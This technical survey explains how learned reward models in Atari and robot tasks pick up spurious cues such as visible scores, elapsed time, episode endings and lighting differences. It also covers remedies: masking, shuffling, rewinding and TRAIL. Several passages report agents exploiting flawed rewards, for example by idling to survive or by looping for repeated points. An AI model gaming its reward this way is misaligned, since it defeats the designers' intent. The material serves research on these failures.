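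In the earlier example with two inputs, $x$ and the distractor $z = 3x$, masking solves the problem completely. Setting $z$ to 0 everywhere removes it from the prediction, so the model has to predict the labels from $x$ alone. But suppose the input contains another correlate, $v = 2x$. Without a mask, gradient descent from zero produces a model in which $z$ supplies 64% of the predicted reward, $v$ 29% and $x$ 7%. With $z$ masked, $v$ supplies 80% and $x$ 20%. The model has improved a little, but it now relies mostly on $v$, which is not masked.

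The open-source library seals, a collection of environments for testing reward learning, includes a ready-made mask for Atari. The mask is a wrapper, code that sits between the game and everything that receives its frames. The user must specify which rectangles to hide, and the wrapper fills them with black or another chosen colour after every step and reset. According to the project's description on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, most of the library's Atari environments still include the score in what the agent observes. A researcher who loads one without checking may therefore be testing a reward model on frames that reveal the reward it is meant to predict.

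### What researchers have covered

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues covered the score in all seven of their games and one other display in each of two games. Brown and colleagues covered more in 2019, when they tested T-REX, their method for learning from ranked demonstrations.

| Game | Christiano and colleagues | Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All games | Score | Score, lives left |
| Beam Rider | Count of enemy ships | Count of enemy ships, sector number |
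| Enduro | "Speedometer" | Bottom half of the dashboard |
| Seaquest | Nothing more | Divers found, oxygen meter |
| Hero | Not tested | Power level, inventory |

In between, a 2018 project that combined preferences with expert demonstrations painted the score black and listed no other masks.

Brown and colleagues explain that they didn't want the network to "only look at the score and recognize, say, the number of significant digits". A network can do this without reading the numbers. A score of 600 takes up more of the screen than a score of 80, so the width of the displayed score roughly indicates its value. With ranked demonstrations, that is enough to get many of the labels right.

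The same worry explains most of the other entries in their column. Beam Rider's count of enemy ships falls as the player destroys them, so it works as a score in reverse. In the racing game Enduro, the player has to overtake 200 cars on the first day and 300 on each later day, according to the Farama Foundation's *Enduro* documentation. The manual for Activision's *Enduro* (1983) describes a counter of the cars still to pass in the lower right corner of the instrument panel. This counter drops by one with every car passed, which makes the reward directly visible. A mask over the bottom half of the dashboard hides it.

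The "speedometer" that Christiano and colleagues covered is harder to identify. The labelled picture in the manual shows an odometer, a day indicator and the counter, but no speedometer. They probably meant the odometer, which adds up the miles driven. If so, they covered a display that Brown and colleagues left in view.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, masked all score-related pixels in six games. They write that the score often leads a reward model to focus mainly on it, but they report no experiment on this. A visible score could be a particular problem for their method, which trains a policy to copy a few mediocre demonstrations, runs this policy with random actions mixed in at five rates, and ranks runs with fewer random actions higher. Those runs should also reach higher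 scores, so a visible score would reveal much of the ranking.

Whether the policy can still see a masked display depends on where the mask is applied. Christiano and colleagues gave the policy and the reward model the same masked frames, so their policies played without seeing the score. The wrapper in seals has the same effect. Brown and colleagues and Li and colleagues describe masking the reward model's frames during training and prediction, but don't mention the policy's frames.

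Masking only the reward model's copy seems the better choice, because it keeps the display out of the reward just as well and leaves the policy with information that may help it play. The mask has to stay on for as long as the reward model is in use. If a researcher removed it after training, the network would receive digits in a part of the screen that had always been blank, and nothing in its training determines how it would respond.

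### What the reward models looked at instead

Brown and colleagues also checked what their reward models used once the masks were in place. They adapted the occlusion method of Greydanus and colleagues, setting a 3×3-pixel patch to the game's background colour rather than blurring a spot, and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. They moved the patch one pixel at a time over each of the four stacked frames, which takes about 27,000 runs of the network per input. For each game, they tested the inputs with the highest and lowest predicted reward in a set of runs that included play better than the demonstrations.

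They conclude that the networks seem to have learned relevant features. The maps support this for some games, but they cover only two inputs per game. They also record only the size of each change, not whether it raised or lowered the predicted reward. And because a small patch covers only part of a large object, the maps don't show what would happen if the whole object disappeared.

It matters whether the true reward depends on each feature that the maps highlight. A feature it doesn't depend on may still be a fair proxy, meaning that the agent can hardly change the feature without earning true reward. A leak is a display, such as the score, that shows the result but nothing about how the player achieved it.

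The maps for Beam Rider are the most reassuring. The input with the highest predicted reward shows the player destroying an enemy ship, and the network attends to the approaching ships and to the shot that hits one. The input with the lowest predicted reward shows an enemy shot destroying the player's ship. Shooting enemies earns points in this game, so the model seems to have found a cause of reward.

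In Breakout, the highest-rated input shows a wall with many bricks missing and the ball heading for another brick. Most of the network's attention is on the remaining bricks, with some on the ball and paddle. The lowest-rated input shows an untouched wall. The bricks are a fair proxy because the player can remove one only by hitting it, and every hit earns points. But the number of missing bricks is a record of past points, much like the score, so a running total was still visible after the score was masked. If the player cleared the whole wall and the game put up a new one, the predicted reward of a model that relies on this number would wrongly drop.

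In Space Invaders, the number of aliens left also indicates the player's progress. The lowest-rated input is the start of the game, when every alien is alive, and the highest-rated one has no aliens left and the protective barriers intact. None of the demonstrations had got that far, so the model must have extended a trend it had learned, probably that fewer aliens are better. This extrapolation is useful, and the policy averaged 1,033 points, compared with 600 for the best demonstration.

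It is less clear whether the model relies on the barriers as a spurious correlate. On the screen without aliens, the network focuses on them and ignores the position of the player's ship. Barriers earn no points, so they don't cause reward. The model may have learned that intact barriers accompany good play, which would give the agent a reason to protect them that is unrelated to scoring. But an almost empty screen contains little else to focus on, and the map can't show whether the barriers raised the predicted reward. A simple test would be to delete them from the frame and compare the outputs. Ignoring the ship is a minor fault here because the true reward counts only points. It would be a more serious fault in a model that learned from people, since Christiano and colleagues' instructions to their human judges describe getting shot as very bad.

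Seaquest has the opposite problem. With the score and several other displays covered, the network attends to the submarine and the enemies near it. The model that Michaud and colleagues trained with the score visible attended mainly to the score, but the two models learned from different kinds of data, so the mask may not explain all of the difference. The new features are relevant, but the highest-rated input shows the submarine in an area with no immediate threats, where it can survive but will score little because most points come from shooting enemies. Even so, the policy averaged 747 points, compared with 600 for the best demonstration.

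Enduro is the clearest case of something getting past the masks. In both the highest-rated and the lowest-rated input, the network attends to the player's car, the sides of the road, the cars nearby and the odometer. The odometer contains no information about how to overtake, but a faster driver will have covered more miles at any given time, so its reading helps to tell a better race from a worse one. This matters more because Brown and colleagues trained the Enduro model on pairs of whole races, keeping only every third to sixth frame, after short snippets had failed to produce a policy that scored at all.

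The odometer may still have done little harm. Activision's rules end the game if the player hasn't passed enough cars by daybreak, so an agent can't keep adding miles without overtaking. The best demonstration had passed 84 cars, well short of the first day's 200. The final policy averaged 587, more than the quotas of the first two days combined. Within a day, an agent can still add miles without overtaking, because the odometer keeps running after the player has met the quota and green flags have appeared. No one has covered the odometer and trained the model again, so the odometer's share of the predicted reward is unknown.

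A high return doesn't prove that a masked model learned the right features either. In Q\*bert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the network's attention was on the blocks, but Brown and colleagues couldn't interpret the pattern. The learned reward also predicted true returns poorly for runs better than the demonstrations. Yet the policy trained on it averaged 32,346 points, while the best demonstration scored 800. The policy had learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, which none of the demonstrations showed.

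### Covering something that matters

A mask can also remove information that a correct reward model needs. According to the Farama Foundation's *Seaquest* documentation, players earn bonus points for the oxygen left when the submarine surfaces, and rescued divers are worth 50 points each at first and more later. Brown and colleagues hid both the oxygen meter and the number of divers on board, so two surfacings can look identical to their reward model but deserve quite different rewards. In the causal graph of Tien and colleagues, the mask has turned a causal feature into a hidden one, which makes the model more likely to rely on anything that correlates with that feature.

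Brown and colleagues still had a reason to cover the meter. Oxygen falls at a constant rate while the submarine is under water, so the meter also works as a clock, which a reward model can exploit in much the same way as a score. The same pixels also carry information that the model needs, so a mask that hides the clock removes that information too.

It is unclear how much this mask hurt performance. The 2018 project left the oxygen meter visible, and its agents didn't learn to surface either. The 2018 paper attributes this to the penalty for ending a game, which was too small to outweigh the extra shooting time an agent gained by staying down. In Brown and colleagues' comparison, that system averaged 500 points in Seaquest, less than T-REX did, although it had learned from far better demonstrations. T-REX's weak demonstrations may also have included few successful returns to the surface,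 in which case the model would have learned little about the bonus from the meter.

The masks may also have contributed to T-REX's failure in Hero, in which the player explores a maze and blows up walls. T-REX scored 0, even though its best demonstration had scored 13,235. The masks hid the power level and the inventory, which an agent might need to judge whether using a bomb is worthwhile. Brown and colleagues attributed the failure to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game. The 2018 system, with only the score covered, averaged about 35,000, but its best demonstration had scored 99,320 and it used 3,400 preference labels. Because of these other differences, we can't tell from the comparison whether the masks contributed.

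The more basic limit is that someone must already know what to cover. This is fairly easy in Atari games, because a person can play for a few minutes and see which displays show progress, though the two lists for Enduro still differ. Outside games, the correlate may not be a display. In a video of a robot cleaning a table, it could be a shadow or the position of a person's hand, which no fixed rectangle would cover. When a robot's data is a list of numbers, researchers can delete whole inputs instead, but they still have to know which ones.

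### Covering everything except objects

One way to avoid listing what to hide is to list what to keep. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, propose a method called OCCAM, which detects the objects in each frame and blanks out the rest. They tried four versions:

- Object masks keep the appearance of each object.
- Binary masks replace each object with a white box.
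- Class masks give each type of object its own shade.
- Planes put each type of object in a separate picture.

The researchers tested the method on policies that trained on the true reward, not on reward models. All the agents trained on the ordinary games with PPO, which Brown and colleagues also used. The researchers then changed the games without training the agents further. Each cell below gives the score in the ordinary game, then the score in the changed game.

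| Change to the game | Plain frames | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball moves away from it | 21.0 → −4.4 | 21.0 → 20.0 | 21.0 → 11.3 |
| Boxing: different colours for the two boxers | 96.3 → −2.4 | 97.1 → 76.8 | 98.6 → 96.2 |
| Breakout: redder paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 |
| River Raid: straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 |

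Binary masks show every object as a white box, whatever its colour, so an agent using them can't learn to depend on colour. Object masks keep the colours and so protect the agent less, which explains the results for Boxing and Breakout.

Pong is closer to the problem of spurious correlates. During ordinary play, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and earlier work had found that agents watch the paddle instead of the ball. The masks helped even though the paddle was still visible. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the focus on objects, together with a convolutional network's bias toward nearby things, leads the agent to use the ball, because the ball touches the agent's own paddle. This may be right, but a result in their appendix weakens the case. An agent trained on plain frames with a different algorithm, C51, scored 18.0 against the altered opponent, so changing the algorithm helped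 almost as much as adding object masks. Each figure comes from only three training runs.

Masking can hide information the agent needs. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river, but the detector treats the river as background, so the masks hide its banks. The agents with masked frames did well on the usual river, presumably because they had learned its course through repeated play. On a straight river, their scores fell by more than 60%, compared with 15% for the agent with plain frames. Testing only on the original game would not have revealed this drop. The tests also used object positions from OCAtari, a toolkit that extracts objects from Atari games, so they don't show how well the method works with a detector that makes mistakes.

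Masks of this kind would solve only part of the problem for a reward model. They could remove the score without anyone having to list it, as long as the detector didn't count the digits as objects. A detector that looks for movement might well count them, since the digits change during play. The bricks in Breakout and the aliens in Space Invaders are objects by any definition, and even as plain white boxes they would show how much the player had scored.

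## Elapsed time, progress and episode length as cues

Masking the oxygen meter in Seaquest removes one cue to elapsed time, but a reward model can also infer time from cues that masking can't remove. Good runs often last longer than bad ones, and later frames usually show a task closer to completion. Sometimes the environment ends the episode at the moment of success or failure. A learned reward that relies on these cues can look good even though the model has learned little about the task.

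### A constant reward for every step

A preference model adds up the predicted rewards over each trajectory. Suppose the network outputs the same number $b$ at every step, whatever the state. For trajectories of $n_1$ and $n_2$ steps, the Bradley-Terry model then gives

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-b\,(n_1 - n_2)\right)}$$

If the network gives every step a reward of $b = 0.05$, a preferred trajectory of 200 steps totals 10 and a rejected one of 100 steps totals 5. The predicted probability of the correct preference is 0.993, so the pair adds only 0.007 to the loss. The network has learned nothing about the task, but it does just as well on every other pair in which the preferred trajectory is 100 steps longer.

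Training also fits $b$ quickly. The slope of the loss with respect to $b$ is $-(n_1 - n_2)(1 - \hat P)$, which is $-50$ for this pair at the start of training. The slope is only $-0.5$ for the weight on a feature whose total differs by 1 between the two trajectories. If shorter trajectories are better, the same process makes $b$ negative.

Clips of equal length remove this cue, because $b$ then adds the same amount to both totals. The loss then doesn't affect $b$, so its value depends only on the initial weights and any later rescaling. An arbitrary $b$ is harmless only if the agent's episodes also have a fixed length. If the agent can control when an episode ends, a positive $b$ encourages it to stay alive and a negative $b$ encourages it to finish quickly.

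T-REX shows how a constant can be added back to the reward after training. Brown and colleagues trained most of their Atari reward models on clips of equal length, but they passed each predicted reward through a sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1, before giving it to the agent, so every step of the game earned a positive reward. This probably helped in most of the games, since a player has to survive to score.

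### Policies that do nothing

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) tested how much reward a learned reward function gives for survival alone. Their method, Bayesian REX, uses the same twelve ranked demonstrations per game as T-REX but produces many candidate reward functions instead of one. A network turns each stack of frames into 64 features, and each candidate is a weighted sum of these features. The program then draws 200,000 sets of weights, favouring those that explain the ranking well. At this stage it compares whole demonstrations, which differ in length, so a constant reward per step can improve the fit to the ranking.

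The researchers noticed that better policies also played longer games. To separate policy quality from game length, they evaluated a policy that never presses a button. The table compares it with the best of four policies partly trained on the true reward. The predicted totals are averages over the candidate rewards, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Game | Policy | True score | Steps | Predicted total | Per step |
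|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Partly trained | 2,587 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 0.019 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | 0.001 |
| Breakout | Partly trained | 41 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 0.014 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 0 | 7,000 | 41.2 | 0.006 |
| Seaquest | Partly trained | 888 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 0.025 |
| Seaquest | Does nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 0.025 |
| Space Invaders | Partly trained | 598 | 848 | 150.5 | 0.177 |
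| Space Invaders | Does nothing | 0 | 504 | 18.8 | 0.037 |

In three of the four games, the learned reward gives the idle policy a higher total than real play. In Beam Rider and Breakout, an idle step earns less than a step of real play, but the idle game lasts long enough to make its total higher. In Seaquest, an idle step earns as much as a played one. The three weaker policies there also get between 0.023 and 0.025 per step, so the learned reward is nearly constant. The learned reward passes the test in Space Invaders partly because the aliens soon kill a player who doesn't move.

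With many candidate rewards, one can also check the 5th percentile of the predicted totals instead of their average. In Beam Rider, this figure is −1,557 for the idle policy and 31.5 for the partly trained one, so the check exposes the problem. In Seaquest, the figures are 842.5 and 25.3, so the check fails. It relies on the candidates predicting different totals for idle play, but in Seaquest nearly all of them overrate it, presumably because they all fit the same demonstrations.

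One extra demonstration corrected the idle policy's place in the Seaquest ranking. The researchers added 3,000 steps of idle play to the ranked set and drew new weights, and the idle policy's average total fell to −321.7. The added game was long but ranked low, which broke the link between length and quality. However, the totals of the four trained policies also fell, to between 0.5 and 3.8, and the policy with the highest score came only third, which suggests that the model had mostly been rewarding survival in Seaquest.

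A reward with this flaw doesn't always produce an idle agent. The agents trained on the original Seaquest rewards scored 607 and 735 points and survived for about 2,200 steps, so they hadn't learned to do nothing, which would have earned far more under those rewards. Reinforcement learning usually discounts distant rewards, which may be why the possibility of surviving an extra 90,000 steps had little influence on them. In Beam Rider, an earlier version of Bayesian REX did produce an agent that exploited the reward by staying alive. It kept tapping left and right to hold its ship between two enemy firing lanes, and scored about 2 points in 2,000 steps. An agent trained on the true reward scored 2,135 in the same time.

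Length also distorted the ranking of human play. One of the researchers played Space Invaders in several styles, including hiding behind a barrier without shooting. Hiding scored nothing but lasted 938 steps, and had a predicted total of 83.0. Shooting only the aliens in two of the columns scored 315 points in 728 steps, with a predicted total of 56.2. When Brown, Coleman and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps of each game, the three highest-scoring styles ranked in the top three. Comparing equal lengths is fairer, but it doesn't change the reward, so an agent that trains on it is still rewarded for hiding.

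### Endings that reveal the task

The way episodes end can also reveal the task. In the usual version of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the episode ends when the robot falls over. Any positive constant reward then teaches the robot to stay upright, because it receives no more reward after a fall. The resulting policy looks as if the reward model had learned that falling is bad.

Christiano and colleagues removed the information given by episode endings from their 2017 experiments. In the robot tasks, they let the episode continue after a fall and penalized the fall in the true reward, so the reward model had to learn the penalty from the preference labels. In the Atari games, they still reset the game when it ended but hid the resets and the loss of lives from the agent, which experienced one continuous episode. For the synthetic labels, they replaced each ending with a penalty in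 every game except Pong.

The documentation of imitation, an open-source library for imitation and reward learning, warns about episodes of variable length. It notes that in two popular test tasks, a reward model only has to learn the sign of the reward. CartPole ends when a pole falls off balance, so any positive constant reward solves it. MountainCar ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any negative constant works. By default, the library stops with an error if a reward-learning method is trained on episodes of variable length. The check doesn't apply to behavioural cloning, which learns from individual steps. *imitation* (2022), the paper that describes the library, says that variable lengths have confounded earlier evaluations.

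In adversarial imitation, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's transitions from the agent's. It assigns each transition a probability $D$ of being the expert's, and the agent is rewarded for transitions that look like the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that one common reward, $-\log(1 - D)$, is never negative, while another, $\log D$, is never positive. Because time after the episode ends counts as zero reward, the first formula always gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode, and the second always gives it an incentive to end it.

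They show the harm with a task that has only three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. A second policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. The best possible discriminator compares how often each policy makes a given move:

| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of looping policy's moves | $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ |
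|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With a discount of 0.99 per step, the expert's route earns $0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 = 1.78$. The looping route earns $0.69 + 0 + 0.98 \times 0.69 + 0.97 \times 1.10 = 2.44$. The discriminator correctly gives the backward move no reward, but going back lets the agent collect the reward for the first move twice.

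The same bias can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper agent with the discriminator's output fixed at 0.5, giving a constant reward of 0.69 per step. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning. A method that scores this well on Hopper may therefore have learned nothing from the expert.

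On tasks that call for speed, the bias has the opposite effect. The researchers used 600 human demonstrations to train a simulated robot arm to reach or push blocks in as few steps as possible. With the always-positive reward, the agent failed completely. They fixed this by adding an artificial state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. This state appears in both the expert's data and the agent's, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert finishes the episode. With this change, the agent quickly learned the task.

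The correction removes the formula's bias, but an episode's ending can still carry information about the goal. According to the imitation documentation, the correction only lets all algorithms exploit that information equally. The documentation therefore recommends fixed-length episodes, and the seals library has fixed-length versions of many of the standard robot tasks. The documentation allows an exception when the ending reveals little about the goal, such as when the task is to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if the robot falls over.

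### When the better clip starts later

Comparing clips of equal length cancels out a constant reward per step, but not a reward that grows during the episode. T-REX's rule for pairing clips encourages such a reward, because the clip from the better run never starts earlier than the clip from the worse one.

Suppose two runs last 1,000 steps each. The worse run's clip starts at a random step, and the better run's clip starts at a random step from that step onward. Ignoring the length of the clips, they start at about step 500 and step 750 on average. If the reward model outputs $ct$ at step $t$, the totals for 50-step clips differ by $50c$ times the gap between the starting points. With $c = 0.0004$ and a gap of 250 steps, the difference is 5, which again gives a probability of 0.993. A model that rewards only elapsed time would match the ranking on every pair, apart from ties, even if someone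 had ranked the runs at random.

Brown and colleagues used the rule because it gave better results than pairing random clips. They suggest this is partly because it encourages rewards that increase as the player makes progress, which is useful if a player can get further only by playing well. The network has no step counter, so it can track time only through something visible that changes steadily, such as the wall in Breakout or the odometer in Enduro.

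Bayesian REX makes elapsed time easier for a learned reward to use. One of the tasks used to train its 64 features is to predict how many steps separate two frames of the same demonstration, which Brown, Coleman and colleagues included so that the features would capture long-term progress. In Breakout, they found that many features change steadily over a game and so track elapsed time, and any candidate reward can put weight on these features.

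Brown and colleagues report that the reward T-REX learned for Pong favours longer games without a clear win or loss. The final policy lost by an average of 2.0 points, while the best demonstration lost by six and the average one by almost sixteen. All twelve demonstrations were losses, and a player who loses narrowly will usually have kept the ball in play for longer than one who loses 21–0. Because the data contained no wins, it could not show the difference between prolonging a game and winning it.

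An occlusion map wouldn't have revealed this fault, because a model that rewards scoring and a model that rewards long rallies would both have to track the ball. The Pong network responds mainly to the ball and a little to the paddles, as one would hope.

### Progress models for robots

Many recent reward models for robots take a video and a description of the task, and estimate progress as a number from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. They are usually trained on successful demonstrations, in which frame $t$ of $T$ gets the label $t/T$. This label is the elapsed time as a fraction of the demonstration's length, rather than something that merely correlates with time.

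In one recording from *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a robot smooths a piece of clothing, loses its grip and wrinkles the cloth again, while the label keeps rising. The label increases by $H/T$ over any stretch of $H$ frames, so every action in an episode gets the same credit whether it helped or did damage. The same state can also get different labels in different episodes, since a slow operator reaches it at a different fraction of the total time. A network trained to fit these differences may use incidental cues such as the texture of the cloth.

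A model can show this bias without any training on such labels. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model for text and images, to estimate the percentage of the task completed in each frame of robot videos. When the frames were in order, its estimates rose steadily whatever the video showed. Their method, GVL, shuffles the frames so that a frame's position no longer indicates progress. It keeps the first frame in place as a reference, because many videos look just as plausible backwards.

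The measure of quality is the rank correlation between the predicted values and the true order of the frames. It should be high for a successful video and lower for a failed one with repeated or aborted attempts. The test used simulated tasks for a two-armed robot that succeeded about half the time. With shuffled frames, successes and failures had clearly different distributions of scores, and a simple threshold identified successes with 71% accuracy. Asking the model directly whether the robot had succeeded gave 62%. Without shuffling, the scores were high for both groups and didn't distinguish between them.

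A model that only counts frames gets a perfect score on this measure when the frames are in order. Shuffling the frames prevents that, but a model can still use a clock or a moving shadow in the picture. Ma and colleagues also note that the measure suits tasks with a single natural order, and that wiping or stirring may be hard to judge.

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) change the training data instead. They cut a successful video at a random point and append some of the preceding frames in reverse order, with progress labels that fall accordingly. A video of a robot grasping a cup then looks like one of it grasping and dropping the cup. For example, if they cut a 100-frame video after frame 60 and append the 20 frames before the cut in reverse, the new video has 80 frames and its last label is 0.40. A model that counts frames would predict 0.80.

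They also limit the information about time that the network receives. Networks of this type normally receive a code for each frame's position in the sequence, but the researchers warn that the model could "cheat" by reading progress from it, so they mark only the first frame. To test both decisions, they used rank correlations to measure how well the predicted rewards rise over successful videos of new tasks, and how well they rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts by a robot policy.

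| Version | Rise over successful videos | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Position codes on all frames | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The last row shows the characteristic sign of causal confusion, since extra information makes the model worse at what it is meant to do. It also looks like an improvement in tests that use only successful videos. The test set is small, with two attempts of each kind for each of 17 simulated tasks, but the drop without rewinding is large.

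ReWiND's rewards also worked for training. On five tasks with a real two-armed robot, an hour of reinforcement learning raised the average success rate from 12% to 68%. Part of the reward came from a person rather than the model, because a person told the system when the robot had succeeded. In simulation, however, agents that got only a success signal learned almost nothing.

Rewinding covers only failures that look like a success in reverse, so it doesn't cover a robot that puts the right cup on the wrong plate or one that stands still. Later methods address some of these gaps. One also repeats frames, so that time passes while the label stays the same, according to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). *Event2Reward* (2026) adds training on how progress changes within a video, and has the network predict whether progress is rising, steady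 or falling.

Zhao and colleagues correct the labels before any model trains on them. For each frame, they find the most similar frame in each of several other episodes and average the time labels of these matches. If the cloth has become wrinkled again, the matches will mostly come from earlier points in their episodes, so the corrected label falls. In 150 recordings of cloth folding, the method classed 13.4% of frames as the start of a setback over roughly the next 1.7 seconds. They had no true measure of progress to check this against, and they describe the effect on a real robot's success rate only as a positive trend.

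The problem was still widespread in late 2026. Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots, labeled with what the robot had achieved at each moment. Some videos showed cases where progress did not increase with time, such as a robot completing a step and then undoing it. The best models' final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to choose which recordings to keep. But their moment-by-moment scores, which an agent would receive as its reward at each step, tracked how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than the state of the task.

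## Rewards learned by telling an expert from an imitator

The reward models described so far learned from scores, rankings, comparisons or progress labels, which all carry some information about how good the behaviour was. Adversarial imitation needs only recordings of an expert, because its reward comes from a discriminator that separates the expert's data from the agent's. The labels therefore record who produced each frame, not how well the task was going. Any feature that appears in the expert's recordings but not in the agent's can be a spurious correlate, even if it doesn't accompany good behaviour.

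### The training loop

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the standard version, known as GAIL. It borrows from image generators in which one network makes pictures while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and store what it does.
2. Train the discriminator for a few steps on a mixture of expert and agent data.
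3. Give each of the agent's transitions a reward based on the discriminator's output.
4. Improve the policy on these rewards by reinforcement learning, then return to step 1.

With $D$ again the probability that a transition came from the expert, the discriminator's training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\log(1 - D)]$$

The usual reward is $r = -\log(1 - D)$, which is the always-positive formula that encourages long episodes.

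If the expert produces a transition with frequency $p$ and the agent with frequency $q$, the best possible discriminator outputs $p/(p+q)$. The reward is high for transitions that the expert makes more often than the agent, so it draws the agent towards the expert's behaviour. If the agent copies the expert perfectly, $p$ and $q$ are equal everywhere. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the discriminator must then output 0.5 in all cases.

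### Why any visible difference will do

Suppose someone filmed the expert in a bright room and the agent works in a dim one. The expert never produces a dim frame, so $p = 0$ for everything the agent can do. The best discriminator gives $D = 0$, so the agent's reward is 0 whether it lifts the block or knocks it off the table.

A real discriminator is less certain, but the reward is still close to zero. Let $\ell$ be the log-odds that a frame is the expert's, so $D = 1/(1 + e^{-\ell})$. Suppose a good move adds 1 to $\ell$, a bad move subtracts 1, and dim light subtracts 6.

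| Agent's move | Light | $\ell$ | $D$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Same as expert's | 1 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| Bad | Same as expert's | −1 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Good | Dim | −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Bad | Dim | −7 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The advantage of a good move falls from 1.00 to 0.006. Using $\log D$ as the reward would keep a gap of about 2, so the choice of formula explains part of the drop. But that gap exists only if the discriminator has learned to tell good moves from bad ones. Once the discriminator can separate the two data sets by the light, its loss is close to zero, and further training teaches it little about behaviour.

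This failure looks different from the earlier ones because the robot arm has no way to exploit its reward. An agent rewarded for survival can collect more reward by staying alive, but the arm can't change the lighting in its laboratory, so it fails to learn.

The same thing can happen without images. In *GRACE* (2025), the learned reward is a short, readable program. One program for the Hopper robot gives a bonus for positive values of one input because, according to its comments, that input is typically positive in expert states. It also penalises positive values of several other inputs, with the comment "learner indicator". Some of these inputs may matter for hopping, but the program scores them the same way whether or not they do.

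### Extra blocks on the table

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) studied the problem in simulated robot arms that learn from camera images. People steered an arm by hand to record 100 demonstrations of each task. The true reward, used only for evaluation, was 1 for each step at which the task was complete, up to 200 per episode.

In the simplest task, the arm had to lift a red cube. GAIL succeeded when the cube was alone on the table but failed when the researchers added a blue and a green block, which the arm could ignore. Behavioural cloning, which uses no reward, did about as well with the extra blocks as without them, so the blocks must have hurt GAIL through its learned reward.

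The blocks started in new positions each episode, so the discriminator could memorise the 100 starting layouts in the demonstrations and treat any other layout as the agent's. Żołna and colleagues looked for this in several ways:

- They started the agent's training episodes from layouts taken from the demonstrations, so that the first few frames no longer revealed the source. From this experiment they concluded that memorisation was a major cause of GAIL's failure.
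- They recorded 25 further demonstrations that the discriminator had never seen. A discriminator without their remedy gave nearly the maximum score to the old demonstrations and only about 0.25 to the new ones, although both showed an expert at work.
- They divided the old demonstrations into two random halves and trained a small classifier on the discriminator's internal features to predict the half. The halves have no meaning, so success requires recognising individual recordings. The features from the discriminator without the remedy supported this better.

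Testing a discriminator on new demonstrations shows whether it has memorised the training videos, but not whether it relies on a systematic difference between expert and agent videos. If every expert video is brighter than every agent video, a discriminator that relies on brightness will also classify new videos perfectly.

The researchers also tested how well agents learn from a discriminator that is always right. They replaced the learned discriminator with a fixed rule that gave a reward of 1 to every expert frame and 0 to every agent frame. With the cube alone, agents reached about half the reward they got with the remedy. With the extra blocks, they averaged less than 5 out of 200. They probably learned something because the algorithm also trained on the stored demonstrations. From these, the agent could learn that states like the expert's lead to reward, even though its own frames never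 earned any.

### A discriminator that must sometimes fail

The remedy, called TRAIL, requires the discriminator to do no better than chance on frames that contain no information about the task. Żołna and colleagues call these frames the invariant set $\mathcal{I}$. The constraint is

$$\tfrac12 \Pr\left(D \geq \tfrac12 \mid \text{expert}, \mathcal{I}\right) + \tfrac12 \Pr\left(D < \tfrac12 \mid \text{agent}, \mathcal{I}\right) \leq \tfrac12$$

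The left side is the discriminator's accuracy on $\mathcal{I}$. In practice, whenever this accuracy is at least one half on a batch of frames from $\mathcal{I}$, training subtracts the usual objective for those frames from the main one. This rewards the discriminator for telling expert and agent apart on ordinary frames and penalizes it for doing so on $\mathcal{I}$.

For $\mathcal{I}$, the researchers used the first ten frames of every episode, before the expert or the agent had done much. Those frames show the lighting, background and starting layout, so a discriminator that relies on these features will distinguish expert from agent too accurately on $\mathcal{I}$ and be penalized. Whether the gripper is holding the cube becomes visible only later, so the discriminator can still use it. In two other tasks, using 1 to 20 frames worked well, but performance gradually declined beyond 20,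 presumably because the later frames show some of the task. Episodes of random movement worked equally well as a source of $\mathcal{I}$.

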